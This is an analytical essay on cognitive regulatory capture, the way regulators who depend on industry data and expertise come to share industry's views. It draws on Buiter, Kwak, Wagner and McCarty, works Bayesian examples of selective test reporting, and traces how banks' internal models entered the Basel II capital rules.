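# Cognitive capture: how regulators who depend on industry expertise come to share industry's view

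## What is cognitive capture, and how does it differ from bribery, lobbying and honest persuasion?

Cognitive capture is a form of regulatory capture in which officials sincerely adopt the aims of the industry they oversee and its view of the facts, without needing to be paid or threatened. The usual explanation is that the firms hold the data, the models and many of the trained people, so officials who work with them every day come to see problems as they do. Economists and lawyers developed the idea mainly to explain how American agencies supervised banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. It could apply equally to telecoms, artificial intelligence or any other field where the regulated firms know the subject best.

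In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the major investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their net capital, the funds a securities firm must hold against losses. The less risk a bank's model showed, the less capital the bank had to hold. An SEC examiner checking whether a bank had enough capital now had to start from the bank's own figures. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014) writes in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that the change made it easier for the banks to run on borrowed money, and that the SEC gained new oversight powers in exchange but hardly used them. An outsider can't tell from the decision alone whether the banks pressured the SEC, whether they convinced it with good reasons, or whether its staff had come to look at risk the way a bank does.

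### From purchase to osmosis

The modern theory of capture begins with the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", which claimed that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). This tradition explains capture by material interests. A few firms have a great deal at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has little, so only the firms organise. Bribery is the crudest way for firms to influence an agency. They may also fund it through fees, press it through friendly legislators, or offer regulators the prospect of better-paid jobs.

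That account leaves out what officials believe. The idea that their beliefs might matter predates Stigler. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is a forecast by an interested party and doesn't show that the commission adopted the railroads' view.

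Willem Buiter, then at the London School of Economics, made the phrase "cognitive regulatory capture" widely known with *Central Banks and Financial Crises*, his paper for the August 2008 gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole. He applied it to the Federal Reserve. In March 2008 the Fed began lending up to $200 billion of Treasury securities to primary dealers, the securities firms it trades with, against collateral that included mortgage-backed securities. The dealer's own clearing bank, acting as the dealer's agent, priced that collateral, using an internal model if necessary. The Fed accepted that price, less its usual discount. Buiter thought this invited dealers to pass off poor securities at good prices. He also cited the emergency interest-rate cut of three quarters of a percentage point in January 2008, for which he could find no trigger except falling share prices and fear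 in the financial sector.

He argued that the Fed had better options each time but passed them over because it listened to Wall Street and believed what it heard. He specified that this involved no buying, blackmail or bribery. The people in charge had internalised, "as if by osmosis", the objectives, interests and perception of reality of the industry they were meant to supervise. He preferred an explanation from social psychology and small-group behaviour, though he did not develop one.

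Buiter's argument is indirect, because he inferred beliefs from decisions. He granted that a fall in share prices can weaken the economy or be an early sign of weakness, so a central bank with no sympathy for Wall Street would also cut rates. He claimed that the Fed cut by more than this could justify, which is a matter of judgement. Few participants at the Jackson Hole conference appeared to support him, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008). He later dated the term to that conference, in the Atlanta Fed's *An interview with Willem Buiter, chief economist, Citigroup* (2013). It is probably a little older, since Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008) describes him as having already made the charge for some time. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, later used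 "cognitive capture" for the habit of solving problems together with a bank instead of enforcing the rules against it.

Kwak's term, "cultural capture", overlaps considerably with Buiter's. Buiter's phrase describes a result, in which the official comes to see things as the industry does, while Kwak's describes one route to it, through the influence that group identity, status and personal ties have on officials whatever the merits of the industry's case. Cognitive capture can also happen without cultural capture. A supervisor who dislikes bankers and never meets one socially might still end up with a banker's view of risk if every figure on her desk came from a bank and she reasoned from those figures in good faith. Her case would be closer to information capture, the influence firms gain by controlling, selecting or flooding the information a regulator sees. Kwak also treats cultural capture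 as a strategy that an industry can pursue, whereas officials can absorb an industry's views by osmosis without anyone planning it.

### Dependence, belief and harm

Writing on capture often conflates the claims that a regulator depends on firms, that its beliefs have shifted towards theirs, and that the public is worse off. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

A regulator is dependent if it cannot do its work without knowledge, data, tools or staff supplied by the firms it regulates. Drug agencies depend on trials that manufacturers run, yet they still reject some drugs. A regulator's beliefs can also change without dependence. An agency with its own laboratory might read an industry study, repeat the experiment, get the same result and change its mind, and the public would benefit. Regulators can harm the public without being dependent or changing their beliefs. The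 Office of Thrift Supervision, a now-defunct US bank regulator, allowed the lender IndyMac to backdate capital injections, which made IndyMac look sounder than it was and let it escape extra restrictions. The agency did not need outside expertise to see that the dates were wrong. Kwak describes it as apparently courting fee-paying "customers" by promising light regulation, and a wish to keep a customer would explain the favour without any change in the agency's beliefs.

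Bribery, likewise, changes what an official does but can leave her opinions unchanged. Lobbying is harder to classify because it is an activity that may work through pressure, evidence or mere presence. Early in 2011, when US agencies were writing the detailed rules for derivatives, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission counted 475 meetings over five months and estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of them. So many meetings may convey threats or good arguments. They may also make one side's way of talking feel normal, in which case lobbying is a cause of cognitive capture rather than an alternative to it.

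Cognitive capture most resembles honest persuasion, since both end in sincere belief. Kwak suggests telling them apart by asking what would change the official's mind. An official who has sold a decision would take a better offer from the other side, and one convinced by evidence should give way to better evidence. But an official who holds a view because her group holds it, or because it carries prestige, may respond to neither, and she will find it hard to say where the view came from.

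### A test for capture, and where it strains

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. Their own definition is strict: capture is the process by which regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims to have found it should be able to do the following:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone else to prove it wrong.
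2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in pursuit of the move, and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or entirely replaced.

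Capture is hard to prove because, as Engstrom (2013) stresses, one has to know what policy would have served the public. In the 1990s, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest", which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Kwak concedes that, although this looks like capture, freeing banks from fifty sets of state fee rules could have made credit cheaper for everyone, and the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. The later financial crisis doesn't settle such questions either, since a policy that was reasonable when officials chose it can still turn out badly.

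One way around the difficulty is to define the public interest by the statute, as Carpenter suggests on ProMarket, an economics site. This works better in some cases than in others. A 1994 US law on abusive home loans covered certain types of mortgage, whoever the lender was. The Federal Reserve fairly clearly departed from that law when it declined to run consumer-protection examinations of lenders that were not banks.

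Requiring evidence of industry action guards against the common error of concluding that an industry secured a rule because it likes the rule. Large textile firms stopped objecting to the American limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, or broad public support for the limits, would produce the same silence. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) also notes that the interests of firms and the public may coincide on some points.

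Cognitive capture fits this test badly because the test requires intent. Suppose a bank believes in its own risk model and hands it over because the supervisor asked for it. The supervisor adopts the model and believes she is serving the public. If the model is wrong, the public is harmed, but Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture because nobody meant to influence regulation. They accept that their test will miss some real cases. Kwak uses the phrase "practical equivalent of capture" when industry gets its way like this, and reserves "capture" in the strict sense for cases where industry set out to win officials over.

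The alternative is to define capture by cause, without requiring intent, and ask whether the officials would have decided differently had they learned the subject from someone else. This seems the better question when officials absorb a view by osmosis, though it is harder to answer, since letters and minutes can at least provide evidence of intent. A looser definition is also easier to abuse. Yackee (2022) drew on 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, and argues that those who lose a policy fight often apply the label differently from those who win.

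### Ideology and ignorance

Officials may have agreed with the industry before they had any contact with it. From Ronald Reagan onwards, American presidents who favoured deregulation appointed people who had wanted to loosen the rules on finance long before they arrived in Washington, and a good deal of academic economics supported their view. Kwak recalled in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the hard part of writing his paper was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official's decisions alone are not enough to distinguish the two, so it is necessary to look at how her views change. Views that come from ideology should be much the same on her first day as after ten years, however closely she works with firms, whereas views that come from contact should drift with exposure.

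The other rival explanation is ignorance. Mark Calabria, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued on ProMarket that people who blame capture often assume the right policy was obvious and something must have blocked it, when frequently nobody knew what the right policy was. The New York Fed deals mostly with a small number of primary dealers. If one of them is in trouble and asks for help, the Fed may conclude that many other banks need help too, and Calabria thinks this happened in 2008. He accepts the term cognitive capture for this, but it results from the information the Fed receives and doesn't require a revolving door. He adds that groups other than industry can have the same effect, since an agency full of lawyers may absorb the outlook of the legal profession.

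Plain ignorance ought to produce mistakes in both directions. Mistakes that mostly favour the industry suggest that the ignorance has a source, and when a regulator depends on firms for its facts, the obvious source is those firms. Ignorant officials also ought to change their minds when somebody supplies the missing argument, but in two prominent cases officials did not. In 2003 the Comptroller's office proposed to override more state banking law and received over 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept its core position. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly and Fed policy did not change. That these officials had heard the other side weakens the case for ignorance, but it doesn't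 distinguish capture from ideology, since a convinced free-marketeer would also have dismissed Rajan's argument.

Kwak admits this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). "I completely concede the identification problem," he wrote, explaining that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that no one collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. His strongest evidence there is a set of internal SEC emails about whom to charge at Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS. The head of the investigating team wrote of defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, an SEC lawyer who wanted a broader case, warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who sponsored such deals, so not everyone at the agency had come to share the industry's view. The emails are good evidence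 of sympathy, but they don't establish that sympathy decided whom the SEC charged, and Kwak allows that the broader case may have been unwinnable.

### Technical rules made across borders

All these cases come from American agencies, which answer to Congress and the courts. In transnational technical regulation, bodies that span many countries write detailed rules. Central banks and supervisors write international standards for bank capital in the Basel Committee, and engineers, many of them from equipment makers and network operators, agree in standards bodies how phones and networks connect. Most of these rules bind nobody until governments or firms adopt them, but adoption is often close to automatic. Because their permanent staffs are small and the subjects are difficult, these bodies rely on outside experts, many of whom work for the firms. Buiter complained in the Atlanta Fed interview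 that the Basel capital requirements were "pointless" because they rested on the banks' private models.

The public also has more trouble reaching a committee that meets abroad on questions few voters have heard of. Even in Washington, Kwak observes, consumer groups struggle to keep pressing their case to agencies month after month. Such a committee often has no single legislature above it, so there may be no statute from which to infer the public interest. Carpenter's benchmark is therefore least available where regulators rely most on industry knowledge.

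## How can reliance on a firm's knowledge change what a regulator believes?

A supervisor who relies on a bank's figures can still disbelieve them, so dependence alone doesn't explain how her view comes to match the bank's. Engstrom calls the change a "creeping colonization of ideas", which describes it as gradual but doesn't explain how it happens. Part of it can be explained by ordinary reasoning from incomplete facts, and the rest by the psychology of dealing with people one likes or admires.

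The firm usually decides which tests to run on its product, because it owns both the product and the laboratory. It learns early which properties are cheap to measure and which make the product look good. Whatever it chose not to measure is missing from the regulator's file, and an official reading the file may have no reason to notice the gap.

To interpret a test result, a regulator needs a model of how often a bad product would have produced the same result. The model often comes from the firm, or from specialists who think much as the firm does. Kwak describes the choice bank regulators faced over value-at-risk, a statistical method of estimating how much a portfolio might lose. The existing capital rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between those rules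 and the new method, which had the support of famous economists but little practical testing.

Agencies also need people who can read the model, and many of these people learned to do so in the industry. At the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, an employee in Louisiana said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies "out on these same platforms". The agency presumably wanted them because they knew the equipment, but they would also have learned on those platforms which faults the industry takes seriously and which it tolerates.

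By this point the official's sense of what to ask also comes partly from the firm. If a bank's model has an input for the chance that a borrower defaults, it is natural to ask whether the bank has estimated that input properly. It is less natural to ask whether a bank's own model should decide its capital at all. An official who does may sound as if she hasn't understood the subject, so the question can go unasked even if nobody forbids it.

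### True facts and a wrong belief

Suppose a product is either safe or risky, and the regulator starts with even odds. A safe product passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and a risky one with probability 0.6, and each test is independent of the others. The firm reports four passes. A safe product would pass four times out of four with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, and a risky one with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.1296. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

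Chance of risk after four passes = 0.1296 / (0.1296 + 0.6561) ≈ 16%

In fact the firm ran six tests, and the product failed two. A safe product fails with probability 0.1 and a risky one with probability 0.4, so each failure multiplies the odds of risk by four, and two failures multiply them by sixteen:

Chance of risk after four passes and two failures = (0.1296 × 0.4²) / (0.1296 × 0.4² + 0.6561 × 0.1²) ≈ 76%

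The firm did not lie, since the product did pass those four tests. The regulator calculated correctly and had no sympathy for the firm. Her only mistake was to assume the four results were the whole record, so she concluded that the product was probably safe when the full record would have shown that it was probably risky.

A borrowed model can mislead the regulator even when the firm hides nothing. Suppose the firm ran only four tests and reported them all, but its figure of 0.6 for the chance that a risky product passes a test is too low, and the true figure is 0.8. The chance that the product is risky is then about 38 per cent, but the regulator still believes it is 16. Publishing every result wouldn't help her, because she would interpret them using the wrong number. She would interpret new results the same way, which makes a borrowed model harder to correct than a missing fact.

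### Why a sceptical regulator can infer what is missing

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed that a firm may gain nothing by withholding bad news. Suppose the regulator knows that the firm ran six tests. A firm with six passes will report them all to distinguish itself from firms with failures. If a firm reports only five passes, the regulator can infer that the product failed the sixth test, because the firm would gladly have reported another pass. The same reasoning applies to a firm that reports four, and so on, until she counts every unreported test as a failure. Economists call this "unraveling". In the example, she sees four passes, counts the other two tests as failures and goes straight to 76 per cent.

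The argument holds only under demanding conditions. The regulator must know that the information exists and which way the firm wants to sway her, and the firm must be able to prove what it knows easily and be unable to forge the proof. In technical regulation, knowing that the information exists is often the hardest condition to meet, because only the firm knows how many tests it ran.

Suppose the regulator thinks the product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and that the firm ran either four tests or six. She expects it to report every pass. If it reports four passes, it may have passed all its tests, or it may have hidden two failures. Weighing both possibilities, she puts the chance that the product is risky at about 37 per cent. That is too high if the firm ran only four tests, and far too low if it hid two failures. An honest firm can't easily correct her estimate, because it can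 show the tests it ran but has no simple way to show that it ran no others.

Scepticism still keeps the regulator from favouring the industry as a whole, provided her assumptions about testing are right. Across many firms that report four passes, about 37 per cent of the products will then be risky, as she expects, although she will misjudge individual firms in both directions. Selective reporting biases her towards the industry only if she underestimates how much firms leave out. That could easily happen if she learned from the firms what a normal testing programme looks like, so the effect of hidden results depends partly on where regulators get their training.

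### Too much information

The unraveling argument also assumes that the regulator can read everything she receives. If the firm reports both failures deep inside a submission of several thousand pages, it has withheld nothing, so she cannot infer anything from an omission. If she has only a week to review the file, she may miss the failures and believe what she would have believed if they had never appeared.

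The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, built a theory of regulation on this problem. She uses "information capture" in a narrower sense than the one given earlier, to mean using excessive information to gain control over a rule. Her main examples are American rules on pollution and toxic substances. From the 1970s, reformers opened agency decisions to the public so that insiders could no longer settle them in private. The law requires an agency to "consider" all the comments it receives but puts almost no pressure on commenters to keep their material short or relevant. Wagner calls this "filter failure".

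A well-funded group can send letters, ask for meetings, follow them with memoranda, file formal comments, petition the agency to reconsider and finally appeal. The agency's staff can't set all this aside until they have formed their own view. Groups with less money drop out because they can't pay for the time and expertise to keep up with the record. The agency then loses the people most likely to tell it which parts of the record it could ignore.

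Wagner argues that this can happen to officials who are determined to resist, and even when the dominant firms aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss would not count the unplanned version as capture, since their definition requires intent. It also needn't change anyone's beliefs. In Wagner's account, a participant can win by wearing the others down, so an official may concede a point she still thinks is wrong. Kwak suggests how overload could then affect belief: people who can't process all the material rely on shortcuts, such as how much they trust whoever sent it.

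Much of Wagner's argument depends on the incentives that American law creates, and it is unclear how far it applies elsewhere. Unlike American agencies, the Basel Committee has no statutory duty to consider every comment, so it can discard a bank's submission with less fear of a legal challenge, though its staff still have limited time. In American telecoms regulation, Wagner reports only "rumblings" of the same problem.

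### Bias without persuasion

After the financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while their opponents wanted the government to leave the market alone. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), the political scientist Nolan McCarty observes that a middle position appears to have won, keeping the structure of finance but giving agencies more capacity and stronger powers. This approach works only if agencies can acquire the knowledge they need, and McCarty's model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) describes a field where they mostly can't.

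In McCarty's model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the more complex the field, the harder it is for anyone else to get that knowledge. The firm can put effort into regulating itself, and the agency learns about the field only by monitoring that effort. The main result is that as policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm prefers.

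Suppose an agency wants a factory to run more safely. It can see how the factory runs under the firm's own rules, but it does not know whether stricter rules would make the plant safer or cause some new kind of failure. The less the agency understands the process, the riskier it is to depart from what the firm already does, so a cautious agency stays close to the firm's existing practice.

A second finding is that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. This leaves a tough regulator with less to learn from. A legislature that wants a well-informed agency may therefore have a legitimate reason to choose officials who are sympathetic to the firm, although from outside this choice would look much like capture.

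In this account, an agency can keep its own goals and opinions and still write rules that suit the firm, because it depends on what the firm knows. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter infer that an advantage for industry in a complex field doesn't prove capture. On their reading of McCarty, relying on the industry may sometimes serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

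The result applies only when the agency can learn nothing except by watching the firm. Moss and Carpenter themselves name American drug regulation as an exception, where the information that regulation produces outweighs the problem. So complexity alone doesn't force a regulator to follow the industry.

### Identity, status and relationships

So far the regulator has reasoned as well as her information allows, but Kwak is interested in influences unrelated to the quality of the evidence. He imagines an agency employee meeting a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. They went to the same law school, so she sees the lawyer as one of her own group. The lawyer earns several times as much, so she sees the lawyer as having higher status. Their children may attend the same school, so she may expect to meet the lawyer again. Kwak thinks each of these could make her more willing to accept what the lawyer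 tells her.

For **group identity**, Kwak relies on experiments in which researchers sort people into groups at random, or by a trivial trait, and have them divide money or play games of trust. In a study by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, participants gave more money to members of their own group and were more likely to reward them and less likely to punish them. In another study, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly formed platoon more than members of other platoons. Kwak also cites an experiment in which Asian-American women performed differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the researchers had subtly reminded them of their ethnicity or their sex. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known effects of this kind, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the others.

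In finance, the idea is that many regulators thought of bankers as their own kind. Kwak counts 148 former employees of financial agencies who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, and infers that regulators and the people lobbying them were often the same people at different stages of a career. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but the person worked for the bank's existing regulator and replied, "No, I'm one of you." The remark suggests that the employee identified with the bank, but it is weak evidence, since large banks have supervisors permanently on site and the speaker may only have meant that he or she worked in the building.

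Regulators' sense of identity can also lead them away from industry's view. People often join the US Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and Kwak expects them to act accordingly. Even among financial regulators, those who see themselves as stewards of efficient markets will find different arguments attractive from those who see themselves as defenders of ordinary customers.

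In an experiment on **status**, Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in effect at random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Stars received better offers. Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund found that low-status participants tended to copy high-status participants who gave to charity first, and that high-status participants copied low-status ones less often.

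Before the financial crisis, finance had money and glamour, and Nobel laureates lent authority to its theories. At the peak, financial firms hired 40 per cent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Kwak thinks regulators gained some prestige in their own eyes by subscribing to the newest financial theory. But he grants that academic support may be a fair guide to whether a theory is right. Officials may defer to a famous economist because of his fame or because he probably knows more, and they behave much the same in either case.

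**Relationships** have influence because people want the approval of those they see regularly. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti studied supermarket cashiers and found that a cashier's productivity depended on the productivity of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared when their shifts hardly overlapped. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman described a milder form of the same pressure after senior Treasury officials invited him to a meeting in 2009. The Treasury gave its guests nothing but cookies, yet he left with more sympathy for the officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little".

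Kwak acknowledges that this pressure need not favour industry, because an official could grow just as fond of consumer advocates. He expects it to favour banks in practice because officials mix socially more with bankers, and because banks can afford to keep meeting with them.

### From the laboratory to the agency

In the experiments Kwak describes, researchers mostly measured money, trust, effort or imitation. None of the researchers asked people to weigh technical evidence about a risk and then checked whether its source had swayed them. The finding that people make a better offer to a "star" suggests that a regulator would give a lower estimate of a bank's losses only if goodwill also affects judgement, which is plausible but not something these studies test.

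Officials also work in a different setting from laboratory subjects. They have to give written reasons, which a superior or a judge may review. Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, whom Kwak cites, argue that agency staff care less about ideology than about their careers, the quality of their work and professional norms, all of which could restrain favouritism. But a laboratory group may last an hour, while a supervisor can spend years inside the same bank. The effect on officials could therefore be smaller than in the laboratory or much larger. The Swiss officers and the cashiers are the closest parallels, because they knew one another and were doing real work, but neither group was judging an outside firm.

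The experiments also can't predict which group an official will regard as her own. Kwak notes in passing that findings about "all human beings" may really be about well-educated Americans, which matters for committees whose members come from many countries. He doubts that anyone could run the experiments needed to isolate these motives in regulatory policy. The American Social Science Research Council (SSRC) similarly observes, in the outline of its project on capture, that culture is hard to measure as a simple variable.

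Kwak also has to explain why financial deregulation happened when it did, since people have always liked their friends and admired success. He argues that these influences grew stronger as finance became harder to judge on its merits, lobbying increased, and the pay gap between bankers and officials widened. This fits the facts, but McCarty's model would also predict better outcomes for banks as finance grew more complex, even if regulators did not admire bankers.

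### How to tell the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms lead to different expectations about where a tilt towards industry should appear and what should reduce it.

| Mechanism | Where the tilt should be greatest | What should reduce it | Must officials' beliefs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Questions on which only the firm holds the data | The complete record, including failed tests | Yes |
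| Borrowed model | Every case officials read through the model, even with full data | A rival model, or losses the model made look almost impossible | Yes |
| Excess detail (Wagner) | Long technical rules that few outside groups can follow | Limits on submissions, or money for other groups | No |
| Complexity (McCarty) | The hardest subjects, whoever the officials are | A source of knowledge independent of the firm | No |
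| Group identity (Kwak) | Officials who share a background with the industry, even when they judge strangers | Recruitment from other backgrounds | Yes |
| Status (Kwak) | The most admired firms and theories | Scandal or prosecution | Yes |
| Relationships (Kwak) | Firms whose staff the official knows | Moving her to a different firm | Not always; she may only want to avoid a quarrel |

The most useful comparison would be between officials who have different ties to the industry but are given the same file. Equally skilled officials should make roughly the same mistake if the information is the cause, but their answers should differ if identity or friendship matters. A survey of Dutch supervisors, some of whom had worked in banks, comes close to this comparison. A count of the evidence in AI consultations can show whose material reached officials, which is relevant to selection and excess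 detail, but it can't show what the officials came to believe.

The influence of personal relationships is easy to confuse with that of the revolving door, because a banker whom an official likes may also be a future employer. Studying officials who are close to retirement and do not want to work for a bank would help to separate the two, since friendship could still soften their judgement without the prospect of a job.

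A regulator's background affects what they know as well as whom they trust. A supervisor who once worked at a bank may approve a model that her colleague would reject, either because she believes bankers too readily or because she can see that the model is sound. Finding out which would require comparing her approvals with the losses that followed, over enough cases to allow for luck.

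## Did international financial bodies yield to banks' lobbying or share their beliefs?

Large banks won important concessions in Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on how much capital banks should hold. Some people involved later said that the banks had convinced the regulators, but other evidence suggests that regulators were protecting their own countries' banks from foreign competitors. The International Monetary Fund also misjudged the large banks before the 2008 crisis, even though it wrote no capital rules for anyone to lobby over.

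### How banks' own models entered Basel II

The Basel Committee dates from 1974, and at the time of Basel II its members came from about a dozen rich countries. Its first capital agreement, Basel I (1988), required banks to hold capital worth 8 per cent of their assets, after weighting each asset by risk. Company loans were weighted at 100 per cent, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies. The risk categories were so crude that a loan to a blue-chip company needed as much capital as a retail customer's overdraft, and a bank could move into riskier lending without holding more capital. It could also reduce its capital requirement through securitisation, which means pooling loans and selling claims on the pool to investors.

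In September 1998 the Committee announced that it would review Basel I. It wanted to keep at least the existing amount of capital in the banking system, make competition between banks more equal and cover more kinds of risk. It published drafts for comment and studied how they would affect banks. But it met in private four times a year and released no record of who attended or which outsiders it had consulted. Large developing countries had a liaison group but no seats on the Committee.

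The political scientist Ranjit Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, reconstructed what happened from Committee papers, press reports and interviews with former members. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for major American and European banks, had been asking supervisors since November 1997 to recognise banks' own measurements of credit risk. Regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists told the September 1998 conference that there were "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings of borrowers, because the ratings were not transparent. Two Federal Reserve economists found that rating systems at large American banks were much less advanced than people had assumed. The first draft, in 1999, gave internal ratings only a few paragraphs.

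In February 2000 the IIF published a report on how robust the banks' models were and also pressed the Committee in private. By the middle of that year every member had come round, according to William McDonough, who chaired the Committee. The Committee's working group on credit risk then began working informally with the IIF on how to write internal ratings into the accord. The second draft, in 2001, set out the method in detail.

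Under the final rules, a large bank could make its own estimates of the probability that a borrower would default, the share of the loan it would then lose and the amount outstanding at that point. A formula in the accord turned these estimates into a capital requirement. The IIF had asked the Committee to recognise banks' own credit risk models, but the Committee kept some control by setting the formula. Smaller banks that could not afford the systems to make these estimates had to use risk weights based on outside credit ratings.

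An American study later found that minimum requirements would fall by an average of 15.5 per cent for banks using the new method. The Committee's own study found a reduction of as much as 26.7 per cent for banks using that method and an increase of 1.7 per cent for those on the simpler one. On these figures, Basel II missed its first two aims. But both studies appeared in 2006, so they don't establish what members expected when they signed the accord two years earlier.

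### Did the large banks win by arriving first?

Lall argues that timing decided the outcome. Regulators and firms invest in their early choices, which makes it steadily harder to change course. The groups that hear about the agenda first, usually through personal contacts, therefore have the most influence. Lall expects this advantage to be decisive only when no well-informed legislature has to approve the result. National parliaments usually endorsed the Committee's agreements, but he thinks the subject was too technical for them to scrutinise properly.

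The IIF had excellent contacts. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee until 1988, was one of the IIF's founders. In March 1995 a later chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to hold confidential discussions between banks and supervisors. Dallara was also a close friend of McDonough's. Before negotiations on Basel II began, the IIF set up a committee to advise on the drafting.

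Other banks became involved after the second draft came out. An officer of an American community bank association told Lall that by then the modelling approach was "already set in stone". The Reserve Bank of India complained that banks in developing countries would face much higher capital charges. When five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process", according to an IMF official who observed the Committee. The rules on credit risk changed little between 2001 and 2004.

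Lall finds the same pattern in securitisation. The 1999 draft gave the safest securitised assets a risk weight of 20 per cent, so banks would have had to hold $1.60 of capital against every $100 of them. After complaints from the IIF and a securitisation lobby, the final weight for large banks using their own models was 7 per cent, which required only 56 cents of capital. Banks using the simpler method still had to hold $1.60.

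Lall also traces the Committee's acceptance of value-at-risk models for trading losses. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard method, which the IIF opposed. It accepted the banks' own models in April 1995, about a month after Padoa-Schioppa and Dallara agreed to their confidential discussions. It did so even though its own tests had shown that different models gave very different results for the same portfolio. Early in 1999 Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that its trading losses had exceeded its model's daily limit on five days in one quarter. The model implied that this should happen on one day in a hundred, or less than once a quarter. Lall found that nobody on the Committee questioned the use of these models that year.

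This account explains well why the decision on internal ratings was hard to reverse, but not as well why sceptical regulators agreed to it in 2000. Small banks objected mainly that the rules were costly and unfair to them, so if they had joined the debate in 1998, they would have warned the Committee more about competition than about bad models. The Committee went ahead even though economists at its own member institutions had already raised stronger technical objections.

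One of Lall's interviews gives evidence of both sincere belief and pressure. The Committee had planned an extra capital charge on credit derivatives, contracts that pass on the risk of a borrower defaulting, but dropped it in September 2001 after the derivatives industry lobbied against it. A Committee member from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told Lall, "We were convinced by the industry" that these instruments needed less capital, and added that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks". The official may not have known whether belief or pressure had mattered more. The interview also took place in January 2009, a few months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when it was less embarrassing to say the Committee had been convinced than to say it had given in.

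The negotiations over Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, offer clearer evidence of regulators holding back without sharing the industry's view. The IIF claimed in 2010 that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1 per cent by 2015. The Committee and the Financial Stability Board, another international body, jointly estimated the loss at 0.38 per cent over five years. A month later regulators chose a minimum that Lall considers far too low. If he is right that lobbying kept it there, the lobbying swayed regulators whose own estimate of the loss was about one-eighth of the industry's. But the minimum for the best-quality capital rose from 2 per cent to 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, and a regulator could see that as a defeat for the banks.

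### How often did access become influence?

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied the making of Basel II using extensive archives and interviews with participants. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but found that this access did not always give them influence. When it did, the rules sometimes became stricter.

Young's earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), examined a wide range of lobbying campaigns, both international and within Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He traced how the campaigns unfolded and used statistical and comparative methods to see which conditions were associated with success. Only a particular combination of conditions produced influence, and he describes that combination as highly fragile. Conflict between businesses strongly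 affected whether a campaign succeeded.

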